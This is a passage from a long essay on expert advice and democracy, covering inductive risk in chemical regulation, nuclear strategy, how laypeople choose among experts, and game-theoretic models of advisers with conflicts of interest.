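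Governments specify ends too, often without attracting much attention. A law may require an agency to keep chemicals "safe". The philosopher Heather Douglas explained in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that American regulators dealing with chemicals that damage DNA assumed no dose was completely harmless, and accepted a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million. Toxicologists can estimate what dose carries that risk, but no experiment could show that one in a million is safe and one in a hundred thousand isn't, so whoever picks the number is choosing part of the end. Lawmakers can pick some of these numbers, but they can't foresee every one that an agency will need.

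### How much evidence is enough?

Douglas's main argument is about *inductive risk*, the risk of acting on a wrong factual conclusion. The philosopher Richard Rudner had given a short version of it in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much stronger evidence to conclude that a drug contained no lethal dose of poison than to conclude that a batch of belt buckles was sound. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they had thought that was sure enough to set it off.

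Consider a regulator who must decide whether to ban a chemical. Let $H$ be the cost of leaving a dangerous chemical on sale, $B$ the cost of banning a harmless one, and $p$ the probability that this one is dangerous. Leaving it on sale has an expected cost of $pH$ and banning it $(1-p)B$, so she should ban it if

$$p > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

Suppose toxicologists initially think there is a 5% chance that the chemical is dangerous. The last column below shows how strong a study's evidence would have to be to justify a ban. Strength here means how many times more likely the study's result would be if the chemical were dangerous than if it were harmless.

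| Cost of missing a dangerous chemical, compared with banning a harmless one | Ban if the chance of danger is above | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| One third as great | 75% | 57 times likelier |
| The same | 50% | 19 times likelier |
| Nine times as great | 10% | About twice as likely |

If the study's result is ten times more likely when a chemical is dangerous than when it is safe, the result raises the chance of danger from 5% to about 34%. A regulator who thinks banning a safe chemical is as bad as missing a dangerous one should leave the chemical on sale. A regulator who thinks missing a dangerous one is nine times worse should ban it. A toxicologist who announced only that the chemical "is dangerous" or "is not dangerous" would have sided with one of these regulators.

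Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, thought the toxicologist should therefore announce neither. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he imagined a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to a child and a vet wants to give it to a pet monkey. The same evidence may be good enough for the monkey and not for the child, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe will serve one of them badly. If he gives them both the probability, each can decide according to what is at stake. Likewise, the toxicologist can report "34%" and leave the decision to the regulator.

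Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that to report a probability of 34% is to accept the hypothesis that it is 34%, which might also be wrong. Jeffrey answered that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, though he counted the objection among the most serious difficulties for his view. The objection may matter less in practice than in logic, because neither regulator would change her decision if the right figure were 30% or 40%. Small errors matter only when the probability is close to the point at which someone would act differently.

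Jeffrey admitted that his proposal looked nothing like ordinary science, since electrodynamics textbooks give Maxwell's equations without attaching a probability to them. He also admitted that the proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how to assign probabilities on given evidence.

### The rats' livers

Douglas found a bigger problem for Jeffrey in research on dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Scientists make choices long before they arrive at a probability, and those choices can push it up or down. In 1978, Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave rats dioxin for two years, and regulators relied heavily on it. Pathologists examined the same slides of the female rats' livers at least three times, and counted a different number of tumours each time: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the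 paper industry in 1990. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree, so they went with the majority view.

A pathologist who treats every doubtful growth as harmless will make dioxin look safer than one who treats them all as cancers. Researchers can often limit this problem by hiding which animals received which dose, so that any bias affects all the groups equally. That could not work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, so a pathologist could recognize the slides from high-dose animals, which also had the most doubtful growths. After the 1990 count, the state of Maine relaxed its rules.

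The scientists also had to decide whether there was a dose below which dioxin caused no cancer. The rats on the lowest dose did not have significantly more tumours than the rats given none. But with only 50 female rats at each dose, the study could not have detected a 1% increase in cancer, which would mean many cases in a population of millions. A larger study would have helped, but even one with 200 rats cost about \$3 million. Countries that assumed a safe threshold allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

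Douglas concludes that scientists should consider the consequences of being wrong when they make such choices, but she does not think wanting a result to be true is ever a reason to believe it. Many of the scientists were already doing something like what she recommends. She told MSUToday that in the papers she read for her doctorate, scientists kept justifying their judgements by citing concern about too much or too little regulation.

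Her evidence is convincing that somebody has to decide how to treat the doubtful slides, but less convincing that pathologists should do it according to their own values. They could report two totals, one counting all the doubtful growths as cancers and one counting none, and the regulator could see whether the difference affected the decision. The philosopher Gregor Betz has defended value-free advice along these lines, using the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as his example. He thinks scientists can avoid value judgements if they state their uncertainty carefully enough.

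*The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a response to Betz, objects that the IPCC's authors still have to translate what they believe into the form in which they report it. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also argues that, for practical reasons, advisers cannot avoid value judgements. For example, the IPCC calls a result "likely" if its probability is at least 66%. An author who thinks the probability is between 60% and 70% must decide whether to use the word, and may reasonably consider the consequences of alarming readers too much or too little.

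That is still a much smaller value judgement than deciding how much dioxin a country should allow. Careful reporting can leave most of the decision to the regulator, but it also gives her a long list of estimates, each based on different assumptions. Two ways of counting tumours and two views about thresholds already give four estimates. She may then have to choose between theories of how cancer develops, which is the kind of question she wanted the toxicologists to answer.

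The philosopher Philip Kitcher accepts that scientists need value judgements, but not that they may simply use their own. In *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011), he says they should use the judgements that people with a wide range of perspectives would reach together if they were well informed and took one another's needs seriously. Scientists would still have to guess what those judgements would be, and their guess could easily resemble their own opinion. In *Du Bois' Democratic Defence of the Value Free Ideal* (2017), Bright sets out the opposing view of the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who thought that scientists should keep their values out of their reasoning so that the public could trust and use their results. For example, a paper manufacturer is more likely to accept a tumour count from a pathologist who hasn't already decided how strict the law should be.

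Other philosophers would have advisers offer several answers. Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, recommends that they draw up several policy packages, each designed for different social goals, without committing themselves to any of them. Edenhofer and Kowarsch similarly want researchers to map several routes through climate policy, with the side effects of each, and to go back to the public when the side effects cast doubt on the goal. This would show people their trade-offs as real options instead of 66 rates of exchange. *Climate science advice and values* (2024) explains that the approach is meant to deal with inductive risk by leaving the final choice to policymakers. But policymakers can only choose from the routes they see, so the researchers who decide which ones to map still have considerable influence.

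### Nuclear weapons

Dahl, who defended the presumption of personal autonomy, chose the hardest case he could find for ordinary citizens in *Las armas nucleares* (1985), a lecture he gave in Chile. He admitted that few subjects seemed to suit rule by experts better than nuclear weapons. He then asked whether nuclear war could ever be right, whether it could be right to threaten one, whether and when a country should use the weapons, what it could aim them at, and at what point it would be better to surrender.

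Whether it is right to use nuclear weapons first depends heavily on how likely this is to lead to all-out nuclear war. Someone may think that all-out nuclear war is never justified but that a small strike against an invading army might be. If any nuclear strike would probably lead to all-out war, she has to oppose the small strike too. She and a general could share moral principles but reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about how likely a small strike is to lead to all-out war.

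Choosing targets raises a similar difficulty. Attacking military targets such as missile bases can kill millions of people, even though it sounds more acceptable than attacking cities. Dahl cites a German war game from 1962 in which all the targets were military and between 10 and 15 million people notionally died. Moscow itself was the most important Soviet command centre. The law provides no formula for settling the matter either. The political scientist Scott Sagan pointed out at the Carnegie Council (2017) that international law forbids attacks that would kill civilians out of proportion to the value of the target, but gives no numbers, so different commanders judge differently.

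Dahl also compares two strategies. One has a good chance of preventing nuclear war indefinitely, but if war comes, almost every American will die. The other is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gives no probabilities, so suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first and 40% under the second. The expected number of deaths is then about the same, a tenth of the population. Military experts might be able to supply those percentages, but they have no special knowledge of whether a 10% chance of the whole country's end is worse than a 40% chance of losing a quarter of its people.

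Experts could not estimate the risk of nuclear war with much confidence. They had no record of thousands of nuclear crises to study, as a surgeon has of knee operations. Dahl thought that they could only guess at such probabilities within a very vague range, and that they fell back on assumptions about how the world works. He mentions the American decision to put several warheads on each missile. Critics correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same and that arms control would become harder. If an expert can honestly say only that the risk of war is between 1% and 40%, Jeffrey's advice to report the probability and let others decide doesn't help much.

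A country's values can change the probability of war once its enemies know them, whereas the hiker's chance of a good recovery from her knee operation doesn't depend on whether the surgeon knows how much she loves the mountains. In 1983, the American Catholic bishops condemned any deliberate start to a nuclear war, and condemned retaliation against enemy cities even after an attack on American ones, but they accepted deterrence. If Soviet leaders had been sure that an American president would follow the bishops' teaching, the threat to retaliate would have lost much of its force. Joseph Nye, in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023), calls this kind of problem the usability paradox: nuclear weapons deter only if there is some prospect of their use, but making them easy to use could have terrible moral consequences.

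Dahl concluded that experts should serve a government and not become one. His argument is very strong against anyone who thinks that skill with missiles brings moral insight. But he agreed that some judgements need specialised knowledge that most people can't be expected to have, and his argument doesn't show that citizens are better than generals at choosing between the two strategies. If there is no expert answer, the builder doesn't have one either, so the best reason for letting him take part may be that he is one of the people who would die.

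### Can anyone be an expert on ends?

Some philosophers think experts can help with moral questions too. Cholbi (2018) argues in *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory* that moral experts must know the correct moral theory and give others good reason to trust their advice. Such an expert could tell the country which nuclear strategy was right, as a surgeon can tell a patient which bone is broken. But philosophers disagree about which theory is correct, and outsiders cannot reliably tell who is right.

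In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) asks for much less. He distinguishes *strong moral experts*, who know the correct moral view and can work out what follows from it, from *weak moral experts*, who can work out what follows from each of several views that might be correct but don't know which is true. He thinks moral philosophers are well placed to be weak moral experts because their training makes them familiar with the main theories. Members of the public would then compare the theories and their consequences, and choose between them.

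For example, someone who supports deterrence may also believe that it is always wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do. She may not have noticed that this belief commits her to opposing a threat to destroy Moscow, even if the threat prevents a war. If a philosopher points this out, she might give up her support for deterrence, or decide that it is sometimes all right to threaten a wrong act. Either way, the philosopher has helped her think about her ends without choosing them for her.

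He can still influence her by deciding which consequences to mention. Mintz-Woo thinks that a philosopher may argue for one view in a newspaper if others are likely to argue for different ones, but that an ethicist who is a patient's only adviser should explain a range of views. That seems right, though it depends on the ethicist being fair to views he thinks are mistaken. The proposal is also about how individuals form their beliefs, so it doesn't settle what a country should do when its citizens have read all the arguments and still disagree.

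### How much of the distinction survives

We can often tell a disagreement about ends from one about means by asking whether the two people would still disagree if they accepted the same facts. The two regulators would, since they both accept the figure of 34% and differ only about which mistake is worse. The saver and the builder might resolve half their disagreement once they know how pensions and unemployment benefits work. This test is much harder to apply to nuclear deterrence, because nobody knows the probabilities, which depend partly on the country's values.

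The distinction therefore works better for sorting questions than for dividing a decision into two stages, in which people first state their ends and experts then find the means. The hiker needs to know her options before she can say what she wants from her knee, and the surgeon needs her answer before he recommends an option. When he discovers that "keep hiking" could mean two things, he should ask her which she meant.

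People can still make some value judgements before the experts start work. A legislature can decide that missing a dangerous chemical is nine times worse than banning a harmless one without understanding rats' livers. If it says so before the pathologists look at the slides, they will know which way to lean when a slide is doubtful, and neither they nor the company paying them will have chosen that direction.

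## How can someone without expert knowledge tell which expert to believe?

A legislature that has decided how cautious to be about a chemical still has to choose which toxicologists to rely on. Similarly, the hiker's surgeon may recommend an operation while a physiotherapist recommends exercises, and both may sound sure of themselves. She can know exactly what she wants from her knee and still not know which of them is right.

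### Why not work it out yourself?

The American philosopher John Hardwig thought that people without expert knowledge shouldn't try to work out which expert to believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), he lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He could look into any one of them, but he doesn't have time to look into them all. He had also struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he doubted he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He concludes that it can be reasonable to believe something without evidence for it, as long as you have good reason to think that someone else has the evidence. If this were never reasonable, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more.

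Hardwig thinks that being rational sometimes means refusing to think for yourself. A patient whose doctors disagree should not diagnose herself after reading about her condition, because even the worse of two experts will usually know more than she does. She can check on a surgeon by asking other doctors about him, but then she is relying on those doctors. Hardwig seems right about diagnosis, though reading might still help her ask better questions. But his advice leaves her with two experts and no way to choose between them.

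In 1957, the economist Anthony Downs argued that voters have even less reason than patients to study. Christiano (2019), in *Democracy, Participation, and Information*, explains the usual version of the argument, called *rational ignorance*. Suppose a voter would be \$1,000 better off under the better party, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election. Finding out which party is better is then worth a hundredth of a cent to her. The argument assumes that voters are mostly selfish, because if she cared about 300 million other people as much as herself, and they would all gain the same amount, finding out would be worth about \$30,000. Surveys do find that between 30% and 60% of Americans get basic questions about politics wrong.

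Christiano replies that people are just as ignorant when they shop. They do badly on questions about what is in their food, how their machines work and which tax rules apply to them. They still get most of what they want, because they follow reliable cues from people who know more. A low score on a political quiz therefore doesn't prove that someone votes against her own interests. He also cites the historian Gavin Wright, who found that Black Southerners lost school funding and other public resources when states took away their right to vote, and regained much of this soon after the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

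Shoppers have an advantage over voters, since someone whose new kettle doesn't boil finds out the same day. But Christiano thinks what matters is whether a society is organised so that people's shortcuts are good. He doesn't claim that shortcuts always work.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one, since it seems he would need to know medicine himself. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) considers five kinds of evidence a novice might use when two apparent experts contradict each other: their arguments, the agreement of other experts, their credentials, their interests and their track records.

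**Arguments.** The hiker can't check most of what the surgeon says about cartilage, but she can notice that he has an answer to everything the physiotherapist says, while the physiotherapist never answers him. Goldman counts this as some evidence that the surgeon knows more, but warns that well-coached witnesses can look better informed than they are. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, expects a well-prepared debater to beat a genuine expert every time, unless the expert is also a skilled debater.

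Lane (2024), in *Experts in Politics*, is more hopeful about judging experts by their arguments. She recommends questioning experts to see whether they contradict themselves, as Socrates did with two Athenian generals who claimed to know what courage was. This is a good way to expose a fraud. But a consistent expert can still be wrong, and many people who do a job well can't explain how.

**Agreement.** The hiker could also ask more doctors. Suppose the question is whether the operation would help, she thinks "yes" and "no" equally likely, and each doctor is right 80% of the time. If one doctor says yes, she should be 80% confident. If two doctors reach their opinions independently and both say yes, her confidence should rise to

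$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.8}{0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.64}{0.68} \approx 94\%$$

because two independent doctors are both right 64% of the time and both wrong only 4% of the time. But if the second doctor just repeats what the first one said, he will agree whether or not the first is right, and her confidence should stay at 80%.

| How the second doctor reaches the same answer | Chance that it is right |
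|---|---|
| Always copies the first | 80% |
| Copies half the time, otherwise judges independently | 86% |
| Always judges independently | 94% |

Goldman proves the general rule. If $X$ and $Y$ are two experts and $H$ is the claim they both believe, $Y$'s agreement adds something only if

$$P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ believes } H \mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false})$$

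The second expert must be more likely to agree with the first when the first is right than when he is wrong. He could listen to the first expert's reasons, look hard for mistakes and agree if he finds none, without having to start from scratch.

Fifty doctors who repeat whatever a famous professor says count as one doctor. If two independent doctors disagree with the professor, and each of these three is right 80% of the time, the professor and his 50 followers have only a 20% chance of being right.

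In *When experts disagree*, Coady denies that Goldman's principle is true in general, and says that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. The calculation above does assume that the hiker knows how reliable the professor is. If she doesn't, the fact that he has 50 followers may be some evidence that he is reliable, as a full restaurant is some evidence that the food is good, provided the followers had good reasons for choosing him.

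Levy thinks that novices can't tell whether experts are independent enough of one another. Scientists constantly rely on each other. Co-authors often can't repeat each other's part of the work, and biologists accept the theory of evolution partly on trust. How much reliance is healthy varies from field to field, and only someone who knows the field can judge it. When people who deny climate change accuse climate scientists of groupthink, a novice can't easily check whether they're right. But a patient can sometimes make sure that opinions are independent, even if she couldn't tell afterwards whether they were. The hiker could see a surgeon at another hospital and not mention what the first one said.

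**Credentials.** Goldman treats a medical degree as another form of agreement, since the examiners vouch that the doctor knows what they know. The degree is therefore worth little if the examiners are wrong. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued that mental health professionals had impressive credentials but doubtful expertise. Credentials also don't help much in choosing between two experts who both have good ones.

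**Interests.** If only one of the experts has a reason to mislead her, the hiker should trust the other one more. Such a reason is often the easiest thing for a novice to find out. Goldman mentions a review of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with non-profit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. But both of the hiker's experts have a financial interest, since the surgeon earns money from operations and the physiotherapist from exercise sessions. Sometimes everyone in a field has the same interest, for example in exaggerating how solid their results are to get more funding, and then asking more of them won't reveal the exaggeration.

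Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence a novice can have. Few people today can work out whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on that day will be able to see whether the astronomers were right. Similarly, a driver who can't repair an engine can tell whether it starts after a mechanic has worked on it. Luck can't plausibly explain why someone repeatedly finds the right answer among thousands of possible ones. Once novices have identified a few real experts this way, they can also put some trust in the people those experts train or recommend.

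Luck is a much better explanation for a good track record when each question has only two possible answers. If 100 pundits toss coins to predict five elections, about three of them will get all five right. Track records can also be hard to obtain, as they are for a juror listening to two expert witnesses. Even when they are available, they can be hard to interpret. For example, a knee surgeon may have excellent results because he turns away difficult cases.

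### Anderson's criteria

The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic than Goldman. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) gives citizens criteria for judging scientists, and says that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can easily apply them to global warming. The Reuters Institute (2026) has since offered her criteria to journalists as rules of thumb for choosing experts.

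Citizens should start by asking how much expertise someone has. Anderson's ranking starts with people who have no scientific training and rises through scientists in other fields, researchers who publish in the field and researchers whose findings others build on, to the field's leaders. Next, citizens should look for signs of dishonesty, such as plagiarism, invented data or money from someone who wants the public to believe a particular claim. They should also ask whether the scientist behaves responsibly by submitting work to peer review, sharing data and answering objections. Finally, they should find out whether the trustworthy experts agree, and suspend judgement if they don't.

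In her example, someone who denies evolution says there are no fossils of animals in transition between species. A palaeontologist lists a series of fossils that lead from a four-legged land animal to the modern whale. The denier repeats that there are no such fossils. You don't need to know anything about whales to see that he hasn't answered the palaeontologist's objection.

These criteria work well for climate change, where thousands of scientists have published for decades and official bodies summarise what they agree on. They help the hiker much less, since both of her advisers are qualified and neither has invented any data. If knee specialists disagree about cases like hers, she can't suspend judgement, because putting off the decision means living with the knee as it is.

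Even on climate change, Anderson notes that American public opinion was far from the scientific consensus, which she blames partly on the country's political culture. Levy thinks instead that people can use such criteria well only if they already trust the right sources. Someone who gets his news from a website that denies climate change can look up who is honest, who answers objections and who has been caught cheating. He will find an answer to each question there, and end up more confident in the wrong experts even though he followed the method.

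Lane complains that Anderson keeps citizens too far from the science. Aristotle thought that someone with a general education in medicine could judge a doctor without being as skilled, and Lane compares this to a gymnastics judge who was never as good as the gymnasts. So a friend who is a nurse might be very useful to the hiker. She couldn't perform the operation, but she might know which questions the surgeon ought to be able to answer.

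### Fields where a novice has no test

Track records are the best evidence only in fields where outsiders can recognise success. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls these fields *obvious*. Aeronautical engineering is one, because anyone can see that planes rarely fall out of the sky. In a *subtle* field, such as particle physics, only experts can tell good work from bad. Outsiders can still trust particle physicists indirectly, since nuclear engineers rely on them and anyone can see that nuclear reactors work.

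A *cognitive island* is a subtle field with no such link to an obvious one. Nguyen thinks morality and art are the most likely examples, and suggests that macroeconomics might be subtle too. He calls high finance before the mortgage crash a "swamp", with tests of success so obscure that for a while it was almost an island.

On an island, people have to choose experts using the understanding of the subject they already have. If their understanding is poor, they will tend to choose bad experts, who will make it worse and lead them to choose even worse experts. Nguyen calls this a *runaway echo chamber*. It can happen to someone who is honest and tries hard. A member of the Ku Klux Klan who looks for a wise moral adviser will probably pick one who makes him a worse person.

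Experts may not be able to correct people's ends, because someone with bad values is likely to choose an expert who shares them. Advice on economic policy is also hard to check. A country that cut its payroll tax can't rerun the year without the cut, so an economist who was wrong about it can go on looking right for years.

### How people choose in practice

Dan Kahan and his colleagues tested whether people judge experts by their credentials or by their conclusions. In an experiment published in 2011, they described fictional scientists with excellent qualifications to about 1,500 American adults. One was a climate scientist. Some participants read that he considered global warming a serious danger, and others read that he thought it was too early to tell. People were much more likely to call him a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert when he took the side popular among people with their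 cultural outlook.

That is partly reasonable, because if you already have good evidence that the Earth is warming, you should have some doubts about a professor who denies it. But most of the people in the experiment were novices, and they were using their own opinion about the climate to decide who was an expert on it. This is how Nguyen's echo chambers start, even though climate science isn't one of his cognitive islands.

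Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, studied how people choose between AI advisers. They asked 121 people in Britain and the United States to fill in a questionnaire about their values and then consider eight dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three chatbots gave advice on each dilemma:

- One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, and appealed to those values.
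- One recommended the same option for reasons that the person cared less about.
- One appealed to the person's values but recommended the opposite option.

People most often wanted to ask the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite of what they favoured. It got about 40% of the choices, ten percentage points more than the chatbot that recommended what they favoured for reasons they didn't share, and eight more than the one that matched on both. When people considered using the chatbots for new tasks, their preferences shifted towards the one that matched on both, but they also became warier of using any of them. They rejected all three in 12% of choices about a consultation, and in 38% of choices when the chatbot would act on their behalf.

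The dilemmas had no correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether people chose well. The researchers also inferred each person's favoured option from the questionnaire, and some people may have preferred the "opposite" one. Still, the results suggest that people want an adviser who cares about the same things they do, even if it disagrees with them about what to do. This is sensible, because a trustworthy adviser has to be guided by the ends of the person advised. But an adviser can easily learn to mention a client's values. If the surgeon tells the hiker that he knows how much the mountains mean to her, she learns nothing about whether he is right about her knee.

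### Do experts on social policy know enough?

Jeffrey Friedman, an American political theorist, doubted in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) that there are real experts on most questions of social policy. Critics of rule by experts more often complain that nobody is an expert on political values or that experts aren't neutral, as Prijić-Samaržija (2015) explains in *The Division of Epistemic Labor in Democracy*. Friedman's complaint applies even to honest experts who only want to find the means.

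According to Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, Friedman thinks that anyone who wants to solve a social problem needs to know four things: which problems are real and serious, what causes them, what would solve or reduce them, and what the solution would cost, including unintended costs. The last three require the expert to understand why people behave as they do. Economists usually predict behaviour from incentives, but how people respond to an incentive depends on what they believe. If the government cuts the payroll tax, one employer may hire more people. Another may save the money because he expects the next government to reverse the cut. A third may pay off his debts because he thinks a recession is coming. An economist can't see these beliefs, and Friedman thinks most economists don't realise they need to. He adds that governments want predictions, so the experts who rise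 to the top tend to be overconfident.

The American psychologist Philip Tetlock found some support for this when he collected forecasts from 284 specialists in politics and economics over about two decades. On average, the forecasts were little better than chance. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi claims more generally that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices', and that experts have much the same biases. This is a serious objection to Hardwig's view that even a lesser expert is better than none, but it applies much more to advice on payroll tax cuts than to advice on common knee injuries.

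Moore has two main objections to Friedman. Friedman uses the word "technocrat" for anyone who thinks of politics as solving problems, which includes ordinary voters and even Donald Trump. Moore thinks this turns a criticism of experts into a criticism of nearly all modern democratic politics. Friedman's alternative is a system that relies less on solving problems from above and more on letting people leave arrangements that don't suit them. Moore points out that somebody would have to design that system, which raises the same questions about what experts know.

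Friedman's argument is also weaker against small-scale policy trials. An economist who compares regions with and without the tax cut doesn't need to know what each employer believes, although those beliefs may have changed by the next time the tax is cut.

Tetlock also found that some forecasters did better than others. He called the worse ones "hedgehogs", because they explained everything with one big idea, and the better ones "foxes", because they drew on many ideas and were readier to admit mistakes. Lane thinks the public can learn to tell them apart. However, the experts most in demand with the media tended to be the more overconfident ones. A minister considering a payroll tax cut should probably listen to the economist who is unsure and wants to try it in two regions first, but the employers' federation can easily find one who is certain.

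## What can be learned from an adviser who has a stake in the answer?

The minister may have nobody better to ask than the employers' federation, because the people who know most about a question often have a stake in the answer. Suppose the hiker has the same problem. She has decided on exercises and wants to know how many sessions of physiotherapy she needs, which for all she knows could be any number from 0 to 20. Her physiotherapist knows the right number once he has examined her. He wants her to recover, but he also earns a fee for each session, so on balance he wants her to have one more session than she needs.

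The adviser's claims are *cheap talk*, meaning that he loses nothing by making them and the listener can't verify them. *Strategic Information Transmission*, by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel (1982), sets out the standard model, in which the listener knows exactly how far the adviser's interests differ from hers. She therefore won't be fooled, but she may still learn much less than he knows.

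### Why exact honesty can't last

We measure the number of sessions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 stands for 20 sessions. Let $x$ be the best number for the hiker, with every value equally likely, and let $a$ be the number she chooses. Her loss is $(a-x)^2$, so large mistakes are much worse for her than small ones. The physiotherapist's loss is $(a-x-b)^2$, where $b$ is his bias. If he prefers one session more than is best for her, $b = 1/20$.

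Suppose an adviser wants his client to have one more session than she needs. If she always believed him, he could say "seven" when she needs six and get exactly what he wants. If she expects this and subtracts one from whatever he says, he can say "eight", and she then has to subtract two. Ottaviani (2000), in *The Economics of Advice*, gives the general argument. If she could work out the exact truth from his words, he would always gain by saying what he would have said if she needed one more session. So no code that reveals the exact number can last, even if both of them understand it perfectly.

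Vague advice can still be informative. Suppose he says only "few", "some" or "many", and she responds to each word by choosing the middle of the range it covers. He can then no longer add just one session, because the only way to raise her number is to use the next word up, and that may give her more extra sessions than even he would like.

For this to work, he must be indifferent between two words when her condition falls exactly on the line between them. The number he wants, $x + b$, must then lie halfway between the two numbers she would choose. That happens only if each range is wider than the one below it by $4b$:

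$$w_{i+1} = w_i + 4b$$

With $b = 1/20$, each range is 0.2 wider than the last. Three ranges of width $w$, $w + 0.2$ and $w + 0.4$ fill the scale if $w$ is about 0.133. Four would not fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2.

| He says | Best action lies between | She chooses | In sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Few" | 0 and 0.133 | 0.067 | 1.3 |
| "Some" | 0.133 and 0.467 | 0.3 | 6 |
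| "Many" | 0.467 and 1 | 0.733 | 14.7 |

At the upper line, for example, she needs 9.3 sessions and he wants her to have 10.3. His figure is 4.3 sessions away from both 6 and 14.7, so he has no reason to prefer either word.

Her expected squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if she asks nobody and books ten sessions. The typical error (the square root of the average) falls from 5.8 sessions to 2.5. If he could choose for her, she would have only one unnecessary session. His advice is much less precise than that because she protects herself against it.

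The ranges are narrower at the bottom because he is never tempted to understate. She therefore learns much more from "few" than from "many", which fits the common-sense rule that advice is most believable when it goes against the adviser's interests.

The adviser gains nothing from his bias. On average his client books the right number of sessions, so he earns no extra fees, and he dislikes her errors as much as she does. Both would be better off if he could commit to telling the truth.

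At most three words can work here, but fewer are always possible. If she expects his advice to be meaningless and ignores it, he has no reason to make it informative. The maximum falls as the bias grows, and once $b$ reaches $1/4$ (five sessions), he can't convey anything. Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum* to Crawford and Sobel's paper, found incorrect statements in the proof that such divisions into ranges exist. The theorem was right, and they repaired the proof.

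A similar threshold appears when the customer says what she wants and the interested party acts on it. Aryal, Termehchy and Winslett (2026), in *Querying with Conflicts of Interest*, searched a large shopping site for a headset and sorted the results by price. The top result was a charging cord, and headphones didn't outnumber other accessories until the seventh page. When they set a maximum price of \$19, the second result cost \$21. In their model, the site follows a request for cheap headphones only if annoying the customer would cost it more than the extra commission on an expensive pair. If the commission is larger, no query she types will change the results.

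### Letting the adviser decide

The hiker could also let the physiotherapist choose the number, which is called *delegation*. He would always give her one session too many, so her squared error would be $b^2 = 0.0025$. That is less than a sixth of what it is when she listens to him and then decides for herself.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that a boss should hand a decision to a better-informed subordinate as long as their conflict of interest is not too large compared with the boss's uncertainty. Ottaviani found that when the possibilities are evenly spread, delegating is better than asking for advice whenever the advice would convey any information.

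| Bias $b$ | Most words that can work | Expected squared error if he advises | Expected squared error if he decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.0308 | 0.0100 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.0608 | 0.0400 |
| 0.27 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0729 |
| 0.30 | 1 (no information) | 0.0833 | 0.0900 |

Delegating the decision uses everything the adviser knows but introduces a small, constant error. If the hiker keeps the decision, she avoids that error but loses most of what he knows. When $b$ is between 0.25 and about 0.289, he can't tell her anything useful, but she should still let him decide. Above that range, she does better to book ten sessions without involving him.

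The result depends on her keeping her word. If he books seven sessions and she cancels the last one, he'll book eight next time, and they are back to cheap talk. Dessein found that even keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. A limit announced in advance can help. If she lets him choose any number up to 19, her expected error falls slightly, to 0.0023. But patients can always stop turning up, so she may find it hard to convince him that she has handed over the decision.

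She also needs to know that his bias is modest. Suppose two thirds of physiotherapists want one extra session and the rest want ten, and she can't tell which kind she has. If she let her physiotherapist decide, her average loss would be 0.085, slightly more than if she asked nobody.

His bias does her much less harm if she doesn't know which way he leans. Suppose he is equally likely to want one session too many, because of the fee, or one too few, because his clinic is overbooked. Ottaviani shows that she can then take any number between 1 and 19 literally, since overstatement and understatement cancel out on average. Because she doesn't discount what he says, he has no reason to exaggerate further. Her expected error is again 0.0023, far below the 0.016 she gets when she knows he wants more. So telling a client about an adviser's interests can, in theory, make the advice less useful to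 her.

Delegation has a further problem if the adviser can decide what to find out. A physiotherapist who makes the decision himself will look into whatever matters to him, which may include how to fill empty appointments. Deimen and Szalay (2017) studied an expert who chooses how much to learn about his own best option and how much about the client's. They found that advice can work better than delegation, because a client who keeps the decision discounts advice based on what suits the expert, and this can lead him to gather information that is equally useful to both of them.

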